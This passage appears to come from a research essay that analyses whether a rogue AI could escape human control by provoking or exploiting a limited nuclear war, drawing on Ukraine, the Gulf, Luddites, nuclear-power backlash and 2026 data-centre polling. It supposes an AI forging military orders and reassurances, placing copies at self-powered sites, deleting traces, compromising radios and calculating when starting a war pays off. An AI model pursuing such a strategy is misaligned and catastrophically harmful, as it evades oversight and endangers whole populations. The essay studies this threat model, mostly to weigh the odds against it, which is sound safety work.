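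Ukraine's crews had help that might not be available in a war between great powers. Other European countries sent transformers and sold Ukraine electricity, and air defences protected some of the most important sites. But Russia repeatedly attacked repaired equipment for years, whereas a limited nuclear exchange might end within a day.

Throughout the war, Ukraine's government kept collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and commanding an army. The Gulf states also kept their governments while AWS lost its data centres. In both wars, power supplies or computers were damaged much more than the state was, which is the reverse of what a misaligned AI would want. A nuclear war could follow a different pattern, since both wars were conventional and neither Ukraine nor the Gulf states lost their national leadership, but the available measurements count against Premise 3.

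Even a three-week outage would be a serious problem for a large site. A 100-megawatt data centre would need about 420 tankers of diesel to keep running, or perhaps 42 if the AI ran at a tenth of full load. Someone would still have to drive the tankers, and hospitals would probably need the fuel too.

### Fuel, ships, chips and workers

War can cut off supplies without destroying the factories that make them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commercial ships stopped calling at Odesa for about five months, partly because of mines and partly because shippers could not get insurance they could afford. In March 2026 Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. Kahn also reports renewed threats to the Red Sea, where 17 undersea cables carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. If both routes failed, an AI's copies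 on different continents would find it harder to work together, and so would the governments looking for them.

War can disrupt the supply of gases that chipmakers need. Qatar normally supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, and The National lists QatarEnergy among the companies that suffered longer-term damage in the Iran war. Chipmaking survived a similar disruption in March 2022, when two Ukrainian companies that together produced about half of the neon for the industry's lasers stopped work. Chip factories kept running on stocks while other suppliers expanded.

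A war over Taiwan would be much harder to absorb. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that it would cost the world about $10 trillion, around a tenth of annual output, and that even a blockade would cost half as much. Lost chip supplies account for a large part of both figures. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so a blockade could stop its chip factories without damaging them. Bloomberg News also reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines remotely if China invades. People might therefore deliberately destroy the AI's future chip supply for reasons unrelated to AI.

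These losses would stop an AI from growing, though it could keep running for years on a well-kept stock of chips. An AI that has just survived a war needs to grow before the governments recover, and sanctions would delay it further. In 2022 the United States and its allies cut Russia off from advanced chips, and TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers. Smugglers brought Western chips in through other countries, but these cost more and were too few for a large data centre.

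Skilled people leave as well. Russia's digital minister said about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country in 2022. Ukraine barred most men of fighting age from leaving and drafted many of them, though it exempted workers it considered essential. A government with such powers can decide whether an electrician repairs the grid, joins the infantry or looks after a data centre's generators. An AI hidden in the data centre would depend on that decision, but it could not explain why it needed the electrician without revealing itself.

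### The exchange that would suit an AI best

A limited nuclear war could still favour an AI under certain conditions. Suppose the United States and Russia attack each other's silos, bases and command centres, and stop within a day. Neither sets off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse or attacks other cities. China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands stay out, so the chip factories and their suppliers keep working. Utilities restore the damaged grids within weeks. The AI has avoided Virginia and put its main copies at sites with their own gas turbines or beside hydroelectric dams.

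The map supports this case. Even a strike that destroyed every hyperscale data centre in Northern Virginia would leave 89% of the world's capacity, and an AI that had prepared would lose a smaller share than that. Meanwhile the two governments would have lost their capitals and most of their senior staff. If humanity lost 60% of its capacity to contain the AI and the AI lost 20% of its capacity to withstand containment, the human position relative to the AI's would fall by half:

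(1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

But if a blackout lasting a few weeks then took away half of what the AI had left, its loss would also reach 60%, cancelling the whole gain.

A crippled state would also make quick repairs harder. To restore a grid in weeks, crews need open roads, fuel, protection from thieves and someone to decide which towns get power first. Utilities can do much of this themselves with help from governors and local police, but those same authorities could send officers to a data centre. The AI would gain most in a period when the electricity was back but the authorities were still too busy to think about the site. That period might last months, which could be enough for an AI that only needed to copy itself abroad but would be very short for one that had to build chip factories.

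If both sides spared the command centres, the war would be easier for everyone to survive, including the AI. Both governments would also still be working and would have emergency powers.

### Whether an AI could keep the war limited

The AI would have to start a war of this kind and make sure it stopped. A capable AI might be better at this than human strategists. It could read intercepted messages from both sides, run thousands of simulations, and forge reassuring signals as well as alarming ones. But much of what decides whether a war spreads is not recorded on any computer. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American leaders did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. A Soviet submarine captain who had lost contact with Moscow reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer talked him out of it, which no analysis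 of messages between the capitals could have predicted.

In Proud Prophet, a secret 1983 American war game in which the defense secretary took part, planners tried using a few nuclear weapons to persuade the Soviet side to stop. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, the Soviet side responded with a much larger attack, and the game ended in a general war. A single game shows only that limited strikes can fail to stay limited, but defenders of limited nuclear war can't point to a real nuclear exchange that stayed limited.

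Striking command centres makes the problem worse, because a ceasefire needs someone on each side who can order the forces to stop and be obeyed. A strike that kills national leaders would help the AI most, but it would also kill the people who could end the war. Russia's Perimeter system is meant to pass on a launch order even if Moscow's leaders are dead. Once the communication links are down, the AI can reach the surviving commanders with forged reassurance no more easily than their own superiors can.

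Some invented numbers show how confident the AI would need to be. Suppose that it has a 40% chance of escaping containment without a war, 60% after a limited war and 5% after a general one. If p is the chance that the war stays limited, starting it makes sense only when

0.60p + 0.05(1 − p) > 0.40,

which means that p must be above about 64%. If three successive decisions by frightened leaders each had an 85% chance of going the AI's way, the chance that all three did would be 61%, just too low.

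If people are already hunting the AI and it has only a 10% chance without a war, p needs to be only about 9%. An AI that expects people to shut it down within days might therefore try to start a nuclear war even if it thought a general war much more likely than a limited one, though an AI that is doing well has little reason to. But a hunted AI would have had the least time to move its copies, fill its fuel tanks or choose the moment, so its real chance after a limited war would probably be well below 60%.

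## Whether survivors would turn against computing and automation

An AI that provoked a war with forged messages would also run the risk that the survivors found out. They might refuse to repair its machines or sell it fuel, and keep computers away from their power stations. On this view, people with no government and few weapons could still stop the AI by withholding what it needs, and the war itself would make them want to. Four things would have to happen:

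1. People learn that an AI caused the war or exploited it.
2. They blame the technology as well as the company or country that built it.
3. They manage without it.
4. They go on refusing it while their rivals do not.

### Who gets the blame for a war

After a nuclear attack, the survivors would soon know which country had fired the missiles. Satellites detect the heat of each launch and radars track the warheads, so the evidence against the enemy would be real even if an AI had forged the messages that began the crisis. The forgeries would also have confirmed what each government already suspected of the other, and few survivors would ask whether the messages were authentic once the enemy had killed a million people.

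The truth about how a war began can take years to come out. In August 1939 SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, which helped Hitler justify invading Poland. The man who led them described the operation six years later, for the Nuremberg trials. In August 1964 the US government told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers twice in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second attack almost certainly never happened, but the National Security Agency waited until 2005 to release its own historian's account of how it had misreported the intercepts. In both cases the evidence survived in archives and people's memories, but a nuclear war could destroy such archives or kill the witnesses.

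A forged order leaves traces in several places. If an AI imitates an admiral's voice and tells a ship to fire, the ship's log shows a call that the admiral denies making and headquarters never recorded. But investigators need more than one of these records, and a strike on headquarters might leave them with only the ship's log. A telephone or cloud company might still be able to trace the call to a particular machine, unless the AI had deleted the entry. The two enemies could prove the most by comparing records, since each could show that it never sent the orders the other had intercepted, but they would have to trust each other enough to do this soon after a war. Neutral countries that had intercepted the same traffic might find it easier to compare records.

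Investigators would also need working computers. Hugging Face's staff relied on AI to reconstruct the July attack quickly, and a town that had already switched off all its computers would find it much harder to learn whether an AI was involved.

People might blame AI without proof. In the spring of 2020, a false rumour that 5G mobile networks caused COVID-19 led people in Britain to set fire to dozens of phone masts, including one that served a temporary hospital in Birmingham. Surviving leaders would also have a motive to say that a machine had tricked them, because otherwise they would have to admit that they had misjudged the enemy. For the same reason, many people would not believe them. So the first step is fairly likely in the long run, at least after a limited war, but it could easily take longer than an AI would need to copy itself abroad.

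### Machine-breaking in England

In 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites began breaking machines that they blamed for low wages and lost work. They destroyed up to £10,000 worth of knitting frames in the first year, according to National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*. They objected to how particular owners used the machines, not to machinery in general. Many of them worked on knitting frames for a living, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates.

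The government sent 12,000 to 13,000 troops. The main wave of attacks was over by December 1812, which the reference publisher EBSCO attributes partly to this suppression and partly to better economic conditions. Isolated attacks continued until 1816.

Farm workers began a larger wave of unrest, the Captain Swing riots, in August 1830. They mainly attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of about five. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compared the locations of more than 3,000 incidents with newspaper advertisements and farm surveys that showed where the machines were. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine, compared with 13.6% in parishes without one.

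Farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, which would distort this comparison. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, so Caprettini and Voth also used soil type, which affected how much wheat farmers grew, to predict where machines would be adopted. They confirmed that the machines were an important cause of the riots. But nearly three quarters of the parishes with machines had no riot. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots needed the right conditions as well as a trigger. They were rarer near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, and the machines caused more unrest where landowners had enclosed the common land.

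A great war would leave many people poor and angry, but it would also kill many workers, and a village short of labourers might welcome a machine that did the work of five people. The English rioters attacked machines that were visibly reducing their income. An AI hidden in a data centre might not put any survivor out of work, and any grievance against it would depend on what survivors believed about the war.

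Machine-breakers might achieve more after a war than they did in England, where both movements faced a state that protected the machines. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 before army units put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Without an army to stop them, they might have destroyed many more. But a guarded building can hold out with little help. In April 1812 about 150 Luddites attacked a mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, and The Victorian Web describes how its owner and a few soldiers held it and killed two of the attackers.

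The riots may have had a lasting effect. According to the summary of an earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article's summary omits this claim, so the claim deserves less weight than the finding about threshing machines. England as a whole continued to industrialise. An AI that could move its copies elsewhere would lose little from hostility in a few districts.

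### Nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power is a closer modern comparison, because disasters turned many people against a whole technology that their countries were already using.

| Country | What it did after an accident | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Banned the construction of new reactors in 1990, after the Chernobyl explosion of 1986 | Lifted the ban in 1993, during severe energy shortages; ran the last reactor at Chernobyl until 2000 |
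| Armenia | Closed its only nuclear plant in 1989, after Chernobyl and a major earthquake | Restarted one reactor in 1995, after years of blockade and power cuts |
| Italy | Voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its last plants in 1990 | Voted against a return in 2011, after Fukushima; the cabinet approved a draft law to allow new reactors in 2025 |
| Germany | Closed 8 of its 17 reactors in 2011, after Fukushima | Closed the last three in April 2023, a few months later than planned |
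| Japan | Had 54 reactors before Fukushima and none running in May 2012 | Had restarted 14 by the end of 2025 |

Germany shows that rejection of nuclear power can last. Its government delayed closing the last reactors by only a few months in 2022 and 2023, although Russia had cut off most of its gas. But Germany could burn coal, build wind farms and buy electricity from its neighbours. Armenia had few alternatives, and many homes there had electricity for only a few hours a day before its nuclear plant reopened. Ukraine had suffered more from Chernobyl than almost any other country, yet it ran reactors beside the ruined one for another 14 years because it needed the power.

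Survivors of a nuclear war would probably be more like the Armenians than the Germans. If they needed computers to get the water running, most would use them whatever they thought of AI. Working governments also made all the decisions in the table, through parliaments, regulators and referendums. Survivors without a government could not close every data centre in a country with one vote, and would have to close them one by one.

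The comparison may still underestimate how effective rejection would be. Hostility to nuclear power often lasted ten years or more, and an AI that depends on diesel deliveries could not wait that long. A boycott of a few weeks might be enough to shut down its machines, though someone would then have to keep them off.

### Opinion on AI and data centres

AI would already have a poor reputation when a war began, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% think AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten want the government to treat keeping AI under human control as very or extremely important.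 But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would rather slow AI's development than stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Data centres are even less popular. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* finds that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre near them, while 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001, even after the Fukushima accident. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports another poll, from August 2026, in which 75% opposed a local data centre. Strong support in that poll series had fallen from 13% in 2025 to 4%. More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centre construction.

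On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states favoured new limits or requirements for data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Across the measures, 77% of voters rejected data centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). One measure in Kansas places a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

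Most opponents of data centres give reasons other than dislike of AI. In Gallup's survey, half of them mentioned the resources that data centres use, such as water and electricity, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that only 14% expressed generally negative views of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) finds that the share who think data centres are mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% in January to 50% in August. A national survey described in TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) comes closer to measuring rejection, since 38% of likely voters wanted a total ban on further construction, though only 18% of those polled gave distrust or dislike of AI as their main worry.

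A war could make the quarrel over resources much more bitter. If a town had no electricity and the data centre beside it still had power, the residents might want to shut it down even if they had heard nothing about a rogue AI. But the measures voters have passed so far would mainly hinder an AI that tried to expand, and would hardly affect one that was already running. Many set a limit of about 25 megawatts on new sites or pause approvals for about 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have permission. The National Law Review suggests existing data centres may even become more valuable.

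Americans also use AI more while trusting it less. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, though only 16% expect AI to benefit society. According to Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026), the other half never use chatbots, and two thirds of these non-users say they are unlikely to start within a year. They would lose nothing by doing without chatbots, but would find it much harder to give up the banks, hospitals and telephone networks that rely on ordinary data centres.

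All these polls measure American opinion in peacetime. They show that the second step, persuading people to blame the technology, would be easier now than in 2021, but they are weak evidence about what hungry people would do.

### Digital services in wartime Ukraine

Ukraine became more dependent on computing after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. A week earlier, its parliament had allowed the government to store data abroad, and officials then copied important state records to foreign data centres. Ukrainians used Diia, a government app launched in 2020 to hold identity documents, to apply for aid and report damage to their homes. They could also use it to verify their identity when reporting sightings of Russian troops to a government chatbot.

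About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The first terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, arrived four days later. Ukrainian units have since used tens of thousands of them to send orders and share drone video.

This dependence has made Ukraine vulnerable. In December 2023 hackers wrecked much of the network of Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and left about 24 million customers without service, many of them for days. A year later another attack took the main state registers offline for weeks, which delayed property sales and other legal business. People coped with both failures until the systems were repaired, and Ukraine did not go back to paper permanently.

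Even while fighting for its survival against an enemy skilled at hacking, Ukraine has restricted only particular products it considered dangerous and has kept using computers. It blocked Russia's largest social networks in 2017. In September 2024 it banned the messaging app Telegram from most official devices because it feared Russian spying, though millions of Ukrainians kept using the app to follow air raids.

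It had a working government, foreign suppliers and electricity for at least part of most days. Survivors of a general war might have none of these, so the usual order of recovery after a disaster is a better guide to their first weeks. Hurricane Maria knocked out about 95% of Puerto Rico's mobile phone sites in September 2017. Amateur radio operators passed messages for hospitals and relief workers, and companies brought in satellite phones and portable masts. People restore communications early because rescuers and food deliveries depend on them, but handheld radios work without data centres, so survivors could do without advanced AI at first. They would miss it more when they tried to ration food across a region or restart a damaged grid.

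### Refusing AI while rivals use it

A region that had given up AI would be at a disadvantage if its neighbour had not. Ukrainian companies, for instance, make drones with image-recognition software that can keep following a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. An army that refused such software would lose more drones to jamming than an enemy that used it. The pressure to return to AI would be greatest just after a war, when people expected the fighting to start again.

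In peacetime, many Americans are unmoved by competition with other countries over AI. In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, reported by the Los Angeles Times, slightly fewer than half of respondents rated competing with China over AI as highly important. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% thought it very or extremely important for the United States to lead in AI, while 22% thought it of little or no importance. An attack would probably shift opinion, but some people would not want more AI if they suspected that AI had caused the attack.

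How widely people would have to refuse depends on what the AI needs. Suppose that it needs only one host among 20 regions, and that each has an independent 90% chance of turning it away. The chance that all of them do is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%.

Even if each of 20 regions were 99% likely to refuse, the AI would still find a host about 18% of the time. A different AI might need new chips, which would require four countries to cooperate at once. If each had a 50% chance of refusing, all four would cooperate only 6% of the time. Regions would not decide independently, because news and fear would spread between them. Still, a boycott would be much better at stopping an AI from growing than at preventing it from running anywhere.

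### Three kinds of refusal

Survivors who wanted to keep an AI away from their machines could refuse far more than they needed to.

| What people refuse | What the AI would lose | What it would cost the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| All computing | Public networks, rented servers and most of its contact with people | Telephones, banking, automatic control of power and water, and much of their ability to find the AI |
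| Advanced AI | Large AI data centres and the people who run them | Expert advice, help with planning and investigations, and some weapons |
| One known AI | Its known copies and stolen accounts, and people's trust in its messages | Time spent on checks |

If survivors refused all computing, they would hinder an AI that relied on public networks, but one running at a site with its own power and guards could carry on. The survivors might lose more than the AI, since chips control most modern vehicles, pumps and telephone exchanges. Some equipment has manual controls. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by sending crews to close switches by hand. This worked because the companies had enough trained staff and older equipment, but few power companies could operate by hand for long.

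An organisation that gives up one device has to trust its replacement. In February 2024 the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, told its members to get rid of their mobile phones because Israel could track them. Many already carried pagers, which seemed safer. That September thousands of the pagers exploded because Israel had hidden explosives in them. The group's radios exploded the next day. Its commanders then struggled to communicate, and Israel killed the leader ten days after the first explosions. An AI that expected people to abandon the internet could likewise try to compromise the radios they would use instead.

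Rejecting only advanced AI, rather than all computing, would harm a rogue AI much more relative to what the survivors gave up. Large AI data centres are easy to recognise from their power supply and cooling equipment, and people could shut them down while keeping their telephones and ordinary servers. But they would lose AI tools that might help them find the rogue system, including the hunter AIs that Vermeer considers. An AI that could run on a thousand chips might also survive in an ordinary office building.

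Guarding against one known AI is the least disruptive option. Companies can cancel its stolen passwords and search their machines for its files, and an officer who gets an unexpected order can call back on a known number. Such checks also help against forgeries by human enemies. But people have to know which system they are looking for. If the AI altered itself or had help from a second system, they might search for the wrong files, and they would have to keep up with whatever it tried next. If the war destroyed the evidence that could identify the AI, survivors could only refuse computing and automation more broadly, which would be more disruptive.

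Survivors might also shut the AI down without turning against computing or automation, simply because they needed the fuel. The diesel that a 100-megawatt data centre burns in a day could run a one-megawatt hospital for about 100 days. A town that took the fuel for its hospital would shut off the machines even if it had no hostility towards them and did not know how the war began.
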